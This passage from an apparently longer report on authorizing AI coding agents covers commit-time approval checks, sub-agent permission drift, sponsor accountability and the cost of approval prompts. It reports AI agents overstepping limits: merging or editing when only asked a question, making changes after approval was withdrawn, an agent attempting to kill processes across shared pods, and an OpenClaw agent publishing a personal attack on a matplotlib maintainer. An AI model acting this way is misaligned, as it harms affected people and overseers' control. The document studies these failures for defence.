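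One common way an agent changes the goal is by treating a question as an instruction. A user on GitHub's forum reported that an agent merged a pull request when asked whether it could. This single report doesn't show how often that happens, but the same kind of mistake occurred in Lim and Neo's experiment. When a simulated user asked how feasible a change was, DeepSeek V4 Pro made the change and replied that it was "fully feasible". Kimi K3 edited files in response to questions in 31 of 100 runs, about twice as often as DeepSeek.

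Those counts include edits to comments and documentation. A human reviewer who did not count such edits disagreed with the automated judge in three of ten sampled cases. The same DeepSeek model served as both the judge and the simulated user, which may have affected the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A question such as "Can you merge this?" is ambiguous because people also use it as a polite request. The agent can answer by reporting that the reviews are complete and offering to merge. If the developer did want the merge, they only need to send a short reply, whereas an unwanted merge may reach customers before the developer notices it.

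### When an approval no longer applies

An approval that was valid when an agent prepared an action may no longer be valid when the action takes effect, because the person has withdrawn it or the facts behind it have changed. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorization to deal with this. "Commit" here means the moment when an action takes lasting effect, not a saved change in Git.

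At that moment, the service that carries out the action looks for a complete justification with five parts:

- a permission that nobody has withdrawn
- current premises, meaning that the facts the permission relied on are still true
- completed dependencies, such as tests that had to finish first
- a match between the permission and the exact action
- a permitted route, for example a task that nobody has canceled.

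In symbols, the service may carry out the action only if

∃J ∈ C such that Valid(x, J)

Here x is the exact action together with the state of the system when the action takes effect, C is the set of available justifications, and J is one justification in C. All five parts must belong to the same J. The check and the action must happen as a single step, so that nothing can change between them.

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about agent products that did something their approval did not authorize. The makers had already fixed the faults. In 12, the approval had never covered what the product did. For instance, a user approved a fixed version of a plugin in Claude Code, but the program installed the latest code from a branch with the same name. In the other five, something changed after the approval. In OpenClaw, for example, a user's approval to run a script still worked after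 someone rewrote the script.

These advisories show that both failures occur in real products, but not how often, because 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw and the count includes only faults that somebody found and disclosed.

Agents might avoid the problem themselves by checking whether their permission still holds. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 small tasks, such as updating records. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During each run, the experiment withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. Some agents received no signal, some received a notice and some had a tool for checking the current status. The table counts runs in which the agent completed the task by making an unauthorized change:

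| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's service refused some of its requests.

The strongest models nearly always stopped when they received a notice. A status tool helped only if the agent used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, compared with 12 of 36 for Sonnet.

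The column without a signal is partly an unfair test of the models, because in 22 of the 36 cases none of their tools could have revealed the change. In the other 14, checking the records further would have revealed it, but GPT-5.6 Sol still made 8 unauthorized changes, Sonnet 9 and Gemma 13.

Someone may withdraw an approval after an agent checks it but before the agent acts. A service that checks the approval as part of the action prevents this. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, checking and acting together typically took about 47 to 57 milliseconds. However, the service can check only the conditions that someone has specified, and it cannot stop actions that reach their target by another route.

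### A merge whose branch changes

Suppose the agent's fix for the date bug is in pull request 48. At 10:00, a release manager reads version A of the branch and approves merging it. At 10:05, another developer pushes a small change, which creates version B. At 10:06, the agent asks the platform to merge pull request 48.

| Part of the justification | State at 10:06 |
|---|---|
| Permission | Still in force, because the manager has not withdrawn it |
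| Premises | Out of date, because the manager approved version A and the branch is now at version B |
| Dependencies | Incomplete, because the tests ran only on version A |
| Match | Correct, because the request names the right pull request and target branch |
| Route | Open, because nobody has canceled the task |

A program that checks only whether the manager approved pull request 48 would merge version B, which the manager has never seen. Under commit-time authorization, the merge fails and the agent needs a new approval.

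The manager approves version B at 10:10, notices a mistake, and withdraws that approval at 10:12. The approval for version A is still in force. A program that checks each part separately could find that the approval for A is in force and that the approval for B matches the current version, and then merge version B even though its approval was withdrawn. To prevent this, all five parts must belong to the same justification. Santos-Grueiro demonstrated such mixing only in constructed cases, and none of the 17 advisories involves it.

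The main branch can change too. If the manager approves two pull requests at 10:00, merging one changes the code that the other will be merged into. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, all five models sent two approved changes together, even though the first made the approval for the second out of date. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, applied both in all five cases.

*Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of merges at a financial technology startup, describes partial remedies that GitHub offers. A repository can require approval of the latest change from someone other than the person who pushed it. A merge queue can require the tests to pass on the combined code. In the example, the first setting would stop the agent at 10:06, and the second would catch a conflict between the two pull requests if a test covers it.

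The drawback is that harmless changes also need approval. If version B only corrects a spelling mistake in a comment, the manager has to approve the merge again. A company can avoid some of these repeat approvals by limiting the premises to facts that matter for the decision, but if it leaves out one that does matter, the check won't detect a change to that fact.

The further an action has gone, the less a withdrawal can prevent. Zhou and Zhang point out that withdrawing access stops future reads but does not remove data the agent has already copied. It also does not cancel a request that another service has already received. If the agent tries to post a comment and gets no reply, the comment may already be public. The agent should check before trying again, especially because it might word the second comment differently, and the platform would not recognize it as a duplicate.

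### Permission passed to sub-agents

An agent can start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of a task. A sub-agent receives the main agent's instructions where a user's message would normally appear. Software that checks the sub-agent's actions against the user's request may therefore compare them with the main agent's instructions instead.

Suppose the developer writes, "Find out why the date test fails, and don't contact the library's maintainers." The main agent tells a sub-agent, "Investigate the date bug and report it to the library." If the sub-agent then posts a public comment, it is following its instructions, which don't mention that the developer forbade contacting the maintainers.

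*MasDrift* (2026) describes a pattern in which the goal stays intact through every handoff, but the user's restriction weakens, disappears and is finally broken. Recording who passed the task to whom does not solve this problem. According to *Bounded Agents* (2026), existing standards can record that chain but do not narrow the permission at each step.

Anthropic's auto mode checks work delegated to a sub-agent at two points. When the main agent hands over the work, the approver compares its instructions with the user's request, while it can still see that the main agent wrote them. When the sub-agent finishes, the approver reviews everything it did, because text that the sub-agent read may have misled it partway through. The approver can then only warn the main agent, which doesn't help if the sub-agent has already posted a public comment.

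The action therefore needs a check as well. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends checking permission at every sensitive action, especially after a handoff, a delay or a retry, and never treating another agent's output as proof of permission. It also recommends giving each sub-agent less access than the agent that started it has. In the example, a sub-agent that only investigates the bug needs to read the library's public page but does not need a credential for posting there.

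Sub-agents can together exceed a limit on quantity even if each obeys its instructions. For example, the developer might allow one pull request, but the main agent might tell two sub-agents that each may open one. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record in which a sub-agent reserves the single permitted use before it acts, so that none is left for the other.

A sponsor can also pass authority to another person, and the same caution applies. Under the rule in *MobileGrail*, "do what Ella tells you" does not authorize a payment to Ella's account, but a request that names such a payment and sets a limit does.

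*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that sub-agents can continue unnoticed after the agent that started them has ended. So when a sponsor withdraws a permission, either the withdrawal has to reach every sub-agent or a service has to refuse their requests.

### Asking once instead of every time

One objection to the seven triggers is that they will bring back the constant prompts and approval fatigue that task authorization was supposed to avoid. Almost any software task involves a locked file, an unclear name or a failed check.

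The best answer is that a trigger doesn't have to interrupt the developer immediately. The agent can leave the step undone, finish everything that its permission covers and then ask about whatever remains. Zhou and Zhang add that an agent should look for another way to do the task before it asks for more permission. In their notation, G is what the agent may already do, and A(π) is what a plan π requires. The agent first looks for a plan of adequate quality for which

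A(π) ⊆ G

that is, one that needs nothing beyond the existing permission. Only if it finds none should it request an extension, accept a more modest result or ask for clarification. They also suggest combining related steps into one clearly limited request.

Some evidence suggests that agents can work this way. In another experiment, Santos-Grueiro had agents fix bugs in a real software library and withdrew their permission to publish to production without telling them. When the publishing service refused the request, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models published to a separate test environment in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. They had permission to use the test environment, and their instructions named it as the fallback, so the result does not show that they would have found a permitted alternative on their own.

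Agents in Zhang and colleagues' experiment also overreached less often when they consulted the user before finishing (14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% when they didn't). The difference remained after adjustment for the model, the agent program, the reasoning effort and the subject area. This doesn't prove that asking caused the difference, because agents may ask more readily in tasks where the limit is easier to see. The simulated user also answered every question and refused every proposed overreach, which a tired developer would not do.

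Agents consulted the user in fewer than a third of the runs, so asking more often would not necessarily mean constant prompts. But the tasks had a five-minute limit, and longer tasks may lead to more questions.

An agent should ask at once, rather than wait until the end, if the missing permission blocks all its other work, as when it cannot log in to the repository. Combining questions also has limits, because a developer who sees ten requests in one prompt may approve them together to save time. If a task repeatedly requires steps outside the permission, the permission probably did not fit the work, and the developer should write a new one instead of approving a series of exceptions.

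### The date test again

The developer's written permission for the date test covered work in the invoice repository, any published version of the date library, one branch and one pull request, until Friday at 18:00 at the latest. Once the agent finds that the library is at fault, it has several possible next steps:

| Possible next step | Trigger | New authorization? |
|---|---|---|
| Install an older published version of the library | None | No |
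| Work around the bug in the invoice code | None | No |
| Change the due date that the test expects | Changed goal, from correct invoices to a passing test | Yes |
| Use another token from the developer's computer to propose a fix to the library | Credential from other work, new audience | Yes |
| Comment on whichever of three similar issues looks closest | New audience, irreversible effect, inferred target | Yes |
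| Switch off a required check so that the pull request can go through | Safeguard in the way | Yes, from someone entitled to change the check |
| Send corrected invoices to customers | Changed goal, new audience, irreversible effect | Yes |
| Push another change to the branch on Friday at 18:30 | Expired permission | Yes |

The first two steps may be enough to complete the task. Suppose the agent works around the bug, runs the tests and opens the pull request. It has also read the three issues and found that only number 212 describes the same error. It can then ask one question:

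> The test failed because version 4.2 of the date library adds months incorrectly. Pull request 48 works around this, and all tests pass. May I post the comment below from your account on the library's public issue 212? It contains no company code. The workaround does not depend on your answer.

The developer can see what they would be permitting, who could read it and what happens if they refuse. If they want different wording, the agent should show them the new text before posting it. Supplying a detail also doesn't count as approving the action. In *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), which covers customer service agents, a customer who explains why they want to cancel has not yet approved the cancellation.

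If the developer doesn't reply until Monday, the original permission will have expired. A "yes" would still authorize the comment, because it answers a complete request, but it would not let the agent push anything more to the branch.

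## Who answers for what the agent does

Suppose the developer says "yes" on Monday and the agent posts its comment on issue 212, but the diagnosis is wrong. The library adds months correctly, and the bug is in the company's own code. One of the maintainers spends an evening looking for a fault that isn't there. The agent can post an apology, but it can't restore the lost time. As the agent's sponsor, the developer has to answer for the comment.

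Answering for an agent involves four duties that people often treat as one:

| Duty | What it requires | In the date test |
|---|---|---|
| Being named | People the agent affects can find out who set it to work | The maintainers see the developer's account on the comment |
| Being able to stop the agent | Someone can halt it and cancel its credentials in time | The developer or an administrator revokes the token |
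| Repairing harm | Someone corrects mistakes and restores what they can | The developer withdraws the report and explains the error |
| Bearing legal liability | A court can order someone to pay | Probably the company, if the comment caused a loss that the law recognizes |

Different people can hold these duties. An administrator may be able to stop an agent without knowing what it was supposed to do, and a company may have to pay for a mistake that only the developer can explain. The sponsor needs at least to know the agent's task and be able to stop it, because anyone the agent is bothering needs a way to reach a person who can.

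### How platforms record the sponsor

When Copilot cloud agent changes code, GitHub lists Copilot as the author of the commit (the saved change) and the person who requested the work as co-author. Each commit links to the log of the agent's session and carries a digital signature showing that it came from Copilot and that nobody has altered it since. A colleague who finds a strange line in the invoice code next year could learn who asked for it and what the agent did. The word "co-author" overstates the person's part, though, since they may not have written or read any of the code.

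Nobody requests each run of a scheduled automation, so GitHub attributes its code and pull requests to the person who created the automation. That person may have set it up months earlier and know nothing about the latest run. If they have since left the team, they may no longer be able to stop the automation.

An agent that runs outside GitHub's service may have its own account, which GitHub's terms of service call a machine account. A person must set up the account, accept the terms on its behalf and provide a valid email address. Several people may direct the account, but its owner is ultimately responsible to GitHub for what it does. Other users may not know who the owner is, because they may see only the account's invented name.

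Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which gives agents identities within an organization, separates technical control from responsibility. According to Microsoft, an owner manages an agent's settings and credentials, while a sponsor answers for its purpose and decides whether the organization still needs it. Owners are optional, but nobody can create an agent identity without a sponsor. Microsoft warns that without assigned sponsors and owners, no human is accountable when an agent accumulates too many permissions or has to be suspended.

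Sponsors can switch an agent off, but they cannot change its settings or switch it back on. Microsoft's documentation used to state that they could switch it back on, but *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a record of changes to that documentation, shows that Microsoft corrected this in September. A sponsor who disables an agent by mistake therefore has to ask an owner or administrator to restore it. This restriction makes sense because stopping an agent unnecessarily usually causes only a delay, while restarting it too early may let it repeat the harm it was stopped for.

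Microsoft also accepts groups as sponsors, and an agent identity can have up to 100 sponsors. Having several sponsors helps when someone has to stop an agent at night, but if fifty people answer for it, each may assume that another is watching. A company can avoid this by making one person responsible and using the group as a backup.

An agent's sponsor in Entra may be different from the person who set a particular task. If forty employees use the same agent, a team lead may be its sponsor while each of the forty gives it work. The company's records then need to show both the sponsor and the person who set the task. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends recording whether an agent acted independently or on behalf of a particular user, and tying each agent's identity to a person, a department or a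 supervising agent. If it is tied to a supervising agent, the chain should still lead to a person, because a supervising agent cannot be held accountable.

Some systems run the agent under the user's identity instead. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a service through which scientists use coding agents on shared computing clusters. Every job an agent submits carries its user's identity and cannot exceed that user's privileges. The cluster's operators therefore always know whom to contact about a job. As with a developer's token, however, they do not know whether the user or the agent submitted it.

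### Two accounts and one person

Many teams require someone other than the author to approve a change, so that two people are responsible for it. Saltzer and Schroeder made the same point in their principle of separation of privilege: if a lock needs two keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it.

A rule that only stops authors from approving their own work can fail unintentionally when an agent does the work. When Copilot opens a pull request, Copilot is the author, so the developer who set the task could approve the result. GitHub therefore does not count approval from the developer who requested the work or from an automation's creator.

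Even a careful requester is a poor second reviewer. A developer who wrongly believes the date library is at fault will tend to accept a patch based on the same belief. A colleague seeing the change for the first time is more likely to question whether the library is at fault.

GitHub can apply this rule to Copilot because it can identify who made each request. If the company runs its own agent under a machine account, the platform may detect only two accounts. The developer could set the task and then approve the agent's pull request, and the record would suggest that two parties had been involved.

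Sharing one account causes the opposite problem. Suppose a developer gives the agent their token and asks it to "clear the review queue". The agent approves a colleague's pull request under the developer's name, and the colleague merges it. The platform counts this as a human approval, although no person except the colleague has read the change.

A shared account also makes it harder to stop the agent and to tell who wrote what. If the date library's maintainers block the account because of the agent's comments, they also block the developer. If an offensive comment appears, the developer can falsely blame the agent or be blamed for a comment they never saw. An agent therefore needs its own account and a record of who directs it. The team's review rule should count the agent and that person as one person.

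### The signature on a Linux patch

Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, take responsibility for each change by adding a "Signed-off-by" line to it. By signing, they certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's license.

*AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, forbids agents from adding this line because only humans can legally make the certification. The person who submits the change must review all the generated code, check that it complies with the license, sign the change and take full responsibility for it.

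An agent may still do most of the work, including finding a bug, writing and testing a fix, and drafting the message that explains it. If it could not reproduce the bug or test the fix, it has to say so, because maintainers currently waste too much time on unverified reports. But the agent must never send anything itself, so the person who answers for the contribution also decides whether to send it.

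This signature means more than GitHub's co-author mark because a kernel contributor has to add their own name after the work exists, whereas GitHub records the requester automatically. Under one version of the Linux kernel documentation, the contribution should also include a separate "Assisted-by" line with the agent's name and the model's version.

The rule depends heavily on contributors' honesty, because maintainers cannot see whether someone read a patch before signing it. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, Sasha Levin, who pushed for the rule at the kernel maintainers' 2025 summit, promised to write it down but did not commit to enforcing it. Still, even if someone signs carelessly, maintainers know whom to question and whose next patch to check more closely.

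### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, closed a pull request from the account crabby-rathbun, which an OpenClaw agent known as MJ Rathbun was using. Willison (2026) describes the pull request as a response to an issue labeled "Good first issue" about a minor performance improvement. Matplotlib accepted new code only if a human who understood it was involved.

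Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then researched his past contributions and looked up personal information about him. It published a blog post that attributed his decision to insecurity, prejudice and fear of competition, and presented invented details as fact. It later apologized, but kept submitting changes to other projects.

Nobody had claimed the agent. Shambaugh wrote that whoever deploys an agent is in theory responsible for it, but in practice nobody can find out whose computer it is running on. No company could shut it down, because OpenClaw is free software that people run on their own machines. He asked the operator to contact him, anonymously if they preferred.

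The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In a statement that Shambaugh quotes, they called the project "a kind of social experiment". They had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, open pull requests and blog about its work. When it told them about a comment, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it.

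The file that defined the agent's personality included an instruction not to back down when the agent was right. It also included instructions not to be offensive or leak private information, and added, "Everything else is fair game." The agent could edit the file itself, and the operator did not know when the line about not backing down was added.

How much the operator did remains uncertain. Shambaugh found that the account had been active day and night for 59 hours, and that the attack appeared eight hours in. This is good evidence that a program was running the account, but a human could still have ordered the attack with one short message. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent attacked him without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The operator had an obvious reason to play down their part.

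The operator should answer for the post under either of the first two explanations. If they ordered it, they used the agent to attack someone, which is the worse case. If they did not, the post was still more than bad luck, because they gave the agent a place to publish, told it to handle criticism without asking, and left it running.

| Duty | What happened |
|---|---|
| Being named | The operator was unknown for six days and then came forward anonymously |
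| Being able to stop the agent | The operator could stop it but let it run for six days after the attack |
| Repairing harm | The agent posted an apology, but Shambaugh spent hours writing his own account to protect his reputation |
| Bearing legal liability | Without a name, Shambaugh had nobody to sue |

The operator apologized too, according to The Decoder, although Shambaugh considered the apology half-hearted. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then became inactive.

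The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept their personal data safe. They also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. These precautions protected the operator but did not protect anyone else from the agent. IMDA also recommends dedicated accounts for OpenClaw agents, but it adds that logs should make every action attributable and that agents should not be left unsupervised for long.

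Shambaugh contrasts the attack with a mistake by the news site Ars Technica, which attributed AI-generated quotations to him in an article about the attack. Ars Technica admitted the error, and its reporter apologized and took responsibility. Both the attack and the article contained falsehoods that a model had produced, but readers of Ars Technica knew whom to hold responsible, and the site had a reputation to lose. Shambaugh wants platforms to be required to enforce rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to their operators.

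### What the law adds

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, someone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defense that the AI caused it autonomously. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added the section, and the civil liberties group EPIC gives its effective date as January 1, 2026.

The section does not make the defendant automatically liable. Under existing California law, people are responsible for injuries they cause on purpose or through a lack of ordinary care. Defendants can still dispute whether their conduct caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or present evidence that someone else was also at fault.

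If a case like Shambaugh's came before a California court, the operator could not avoid liability by arguing that the agent wrote the post on its own. The operator could still argue that the attack was unforeseeable, and Shambaugh's lawyers could answer by pointing to the instructions about standing firm and not asking. But such a lawsuit needs a defendant, so the rule helps little while the operator stays anonymous.

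California did not write the rule specifically for coding agents. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) mentions self-driving vehicles, medical diagnosis and home security systems as settings where automated systems can make critical errors.

Singapore's government took a different approach in January 2026, when it announced the IMDA framework as guidance for organizations, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the country's digital ministry. The framework describes good practice and does not itself require anyone to pay compensation for harm. Its central principle is that the organizations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do.

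IMDA divides the work of applying that principle among several groups. Leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they may access. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, security teams protect them from attack, and users follow the company's policies and report problems. Contracts with outside suppliers should state each party's obligations.

One of the framework's examples comes from PwC Singapore, which uses three agents to draft parts of its internal reports. A "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use of the system, a technical team maintains its safeguards, and the people who use a draft have to check it first. An employee who misses an error in a draft is therefore not the only person responsible.

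### Why the sponsor should answer

The sponsor chose to use an agent, gave it a goal and a credential, and expected to benefit from the result. The people affected by the agent did none of this, and neither the date library's maintainers nor Shambaugh had any say in what an agent's instructions allowed. The agent has no money to compensate them, and a penalty would not deter it. If the sponsor does not answer for an external action, outsiders are left to bear the harm, and the sponsor has little reason to set narrower limits next time.

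This argument also applies to actions that the sponsor never authorized. OpenAI had not authorized pull request 287 but still had to close it. If an agent ignores a ban, its sponsor deserves less blame but is still best placed to stop the agent and correct the record.

Shambaugh quotes a comment from MJ Rathbun's account that takes the opposite view, that a boss can correct, retrain or dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can do little to an agent except add a note to its instructions. But the operator could have required approval for every post, taken away the agent's credentials or shut it down, which is more control than most employers have over an employee.

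### Blame without control

Not every sponsor has as much control as that operator. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) warns that the wrong person can be blamed when an automated system fails. She argues that the human closest to a complex system can absorb the blame and so protect the system and the organizations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the blame fell on the pilots, although the automation had handed them control in a confusing situation.

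A permission prompt can also shift blame from a company to a developer. Suppose a company requires its developers to use an agent, chooses the settings and expects twice as many fixes each week. One developer clicks "yes" on the sixtieth prompt of the day, and the command deletes customer records. The log shows who approved it. But Anthropic's testers rarely refused even a clearly dangerous command after that many prompts, so the company had relied on a safeguard that would probably have failed with almost anyone.

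Entra's division of roles creates a similar risk. The sponsor answers for an agent whose settings only others can change. The sponsor can switch the agent off, but this helps only after the sponsor has noticed something wrong.

Elish's warning applies much less to the matplotlib operator, who chose the software, set the agent's task and told it not to ask questions. The warning shows that no one should be blamed or made to pay just because their name is in a log. Companies still have a reason to name employees as sponsors, because outsiders need someone to contact.

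### Sharing responsibility

A fairer rule is that each party answers for what it controlled:

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | The goal, the limits and when the agent runs | Careless instructions and ignored complaints |
| Employer | Which agents people use, what access they get and how much time people have to review | Excessive access, unrealistic targets and the cost of repairing harm to outsiders |
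| Maker of the agent | The software, its default settings and what its prompts show | Misleading prompts, limits that don't hold and stop commands that don't work |

Several earlier cases fit this division. In the Claude Code plugin case, the user had made a reasonable decision, and the maker was at fault. Replit controlled its agent's access to the live database, so it shares responsibility for the deletion with anyone who relied on a written code freeze. OpenClaw's operators bear more of the responsibility because they configure and run the software themselves.

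Employers can check whether their sponsors have any real control. IMDA recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond to its requests. If a company's records show that its developers approve most commands within a second, it can't fairly claim to have relied on their careful review.

When several parties share responsibility, each can blame another. IMDA acknowledges that this arrangement can diffuse accountability. Outsiders should therefore be able to deal with one named person, and the employer should repair the harm before arguing with its supplier about who pays. California's law allows for this, since a defendant who cannot blame the AI may still present evidence that another company was partly at fault.

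The developer should withdraw the mistaken report on issue 212 and explain the error, because the maintainers know the developer's name and the developer approved the text. If a software fault had posted different text from what the prompt showed, the developer should still correct it, but the maker should answer for the fault. If the company expected ten such reports a week from each developer, it should answer for that target.

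## Weighing review time against unsupervised risk

An employer that controls how much time its developers have for review must also decide how they should spend it. Every approval prompt uses some of that time, but any action that runs without one carries some risk. The two can be compared with a simple model.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, d the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action, L the loss if it goes ahead, and c the burden of asking. L and c must be in the same unit, such as hours of work.

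Without a prompt, the expected loss is p × L. With a prompt, the company pays c and still suffers the loss when the reviewer misses a harmful action, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. The prompt is worth its cost if the second amount is smaller, which is true when

p × d × L > c

Suppose a prompt takes a developer 10 seconds and one action in 1,000 is harmful. Both figures are invented. The detection rates, 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts, come from Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers.

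| Chance of harm (invented) | Detection rate | Asking pays if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | About 3 hours of work |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | About 16 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | About 56 hours |
| 1 in 10 | 17% | About 10 minutes |
| 1 in 10 | 5% | About 33 minutes |

On these figures, the risk of losing an afternoon's unsaved work would easily justify a prompt before the few commands that have a one-in-ten chance of causing such a loss, but not before every command.

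The row with perfect detection is the standard cost-loss model, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) traces to work from 1977. The model's rule is to review whenever p is greater than c / L. For reviewers who make mistakes, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule equivalent to the formula above.

### What the model leaves out

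A reviewer may also refuse a harmless action. If developers wrongly refuse 2% of harmless actions and each refusal wastes five minutes, that adds six seconds to the average prompt. With those invented figures, the 16-hour threshold rises to about 26 hours. Wrong refusals by an automated approver also waste time. Gusto told Anthropic that auto mode had blocked something in about 10% of its sessions, but did not say how many of those blocks were mistakes.

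The ten seconds also don't include the time a developer needs to get back to other work. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) separate the burden of notifying a person from the burdens of getting an answer and waiting for it. They find that an agent with other work can benefit from asking early, because the person may answer while it continues. In the date test, the agent could ask about the public comment first and then work around the bug. Saving every question for the end means fewer interruptions but may delay the task.

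Their model also covers several agents that share one person's attention. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that accounted for how tasks delay one another had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three common rules for when to ask. But the model assumes that the person always answers correctly, which Anthropic's testers rarely did.

Prompts also affect one another. Suppose one action in a session has a one-in-ten chance of causing a 40-hour loss. At a detection rate of 17%, a prompt for that action saves an average of about 41 minutes, but at 5% it saves only 12. If 50 routine prompts come first and lower the rate from 17% to 5%, answering them takes about eight minutes, and the drop adds about 29 minutes to the expected loss.

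A prompt is also worth less if another check would catch the same action. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, the testers stopped only six that the automated approver had allowed. If the approver already checks every command, and one in 1,000 is dangerous, adding a ten-second prompt to each command would be worthwhile only if a dangerous command caused a loss of more than about 490 hours. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on six cases, and it does not apply to decisions that depend on information only the developer has.

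Finally, L has to include losses to other people. A company that counts only its own time will require approval too rarely before its agent posts on a stranger's issue page, because a bad comment mostly harms the maintainers.

### Rare and very large losses

The model is least reliable when p is very small and L is very large. Suppose an action could destroy 10,000 hours of work, about five years for one person. At a detection rate of 17%, a ten-second prompt saves more time than it takes, on average, if the chance of harm exceeds about 1 in 610,000.

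Ordinary experience can't establish that the chance is smaller than that. After n harmless actions, the chance of harm could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. The company would therefore need about 1.8 million harmless actions of the same kind, under the same conditions, before it could drop the prompt on this basis. A new model or credential would change those conditions.

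Minimizing an average may also be the wrong goal. In the model, a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million hours counts the same as the certain loss of one hour. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost a million hours has good reason to spend far more than one hour to prevent that loss.

However, an approval prompt can be a weak safeguard even when the possible loss is large. A prompt that catches 5% of harmful actions leaves 95% of the risk. In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of containers) and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode blocked the commands, but a credential limited to the user's own jobs would have protected other people's jobs even if auto mode had missed the commands.

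### The cost to reviewers

Permission prompts are only part of the review work that agents create. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer.

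By April 2026, each active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| At least one automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
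| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |

The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. People's attention for careful review seems to have stayed fairly fixed as the number of changes grew. Pull requests labeled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others by the same author, after adjusting for month and size of change.

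The company did not see a sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes declined slightly, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. This is some evidence that the company could review less without lowering quality, but He and colleagues point out that these measures miss undiscovered defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

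Reviewers at other companies are under pressure too. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents write. Some companies have concluded that people should stop reviewing this code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

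### Output under auto mode

Fewer prompts may let developers produce more. Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, users of the mode "ship about 25% more PRs". It does not explain how it made the comparison or whether it adjusted for differences between users.

Such differences can be large. In the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters of AI tools opened nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than their coworkers even before they adopted the tools. If the most productive developers are also the first to choose auto mode, they would have more pull requests even if auto mode made no difference to their work.

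He and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing each developer's output with their own earlier output and with that of colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Their main estimate was that AI had increased output 1.46-fold, well below the doubling in the raw figures. Developers still chose when to adopt the tools, so the researchers are more confident that output rose than they are about the size of the increase. Anthropic could test auto mode more convincingly by assigning it to some teams at random.

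Even if the 25% is accurate, extra review time offsets some of the saving. Suppose a team opens 25 pull requests a week instead of 20 and each takes half an hour to review. The extra reviews take 2.5 hours, as long as answering 900 ten-second prompts. The team may welcome the additional changes, but somebody has to find time to review them or decide that some need no review.

### Confidence levels in GitHub Issues

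A company can save review time by grouping an agent's actions into tiers and requiring approval for only some of them. In July 2026, GitHub introduced such a system for agents that sort issues. The agent rates its confidence in each change as high, medium or low and records a reason. GitHub applies the high-confidence changes and holds the rest in a panel, where a person can accept or decline them one by one or all at once.

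GitHub's *About rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues* lists four levels that a repository can use:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Full control | A person reviews every change |
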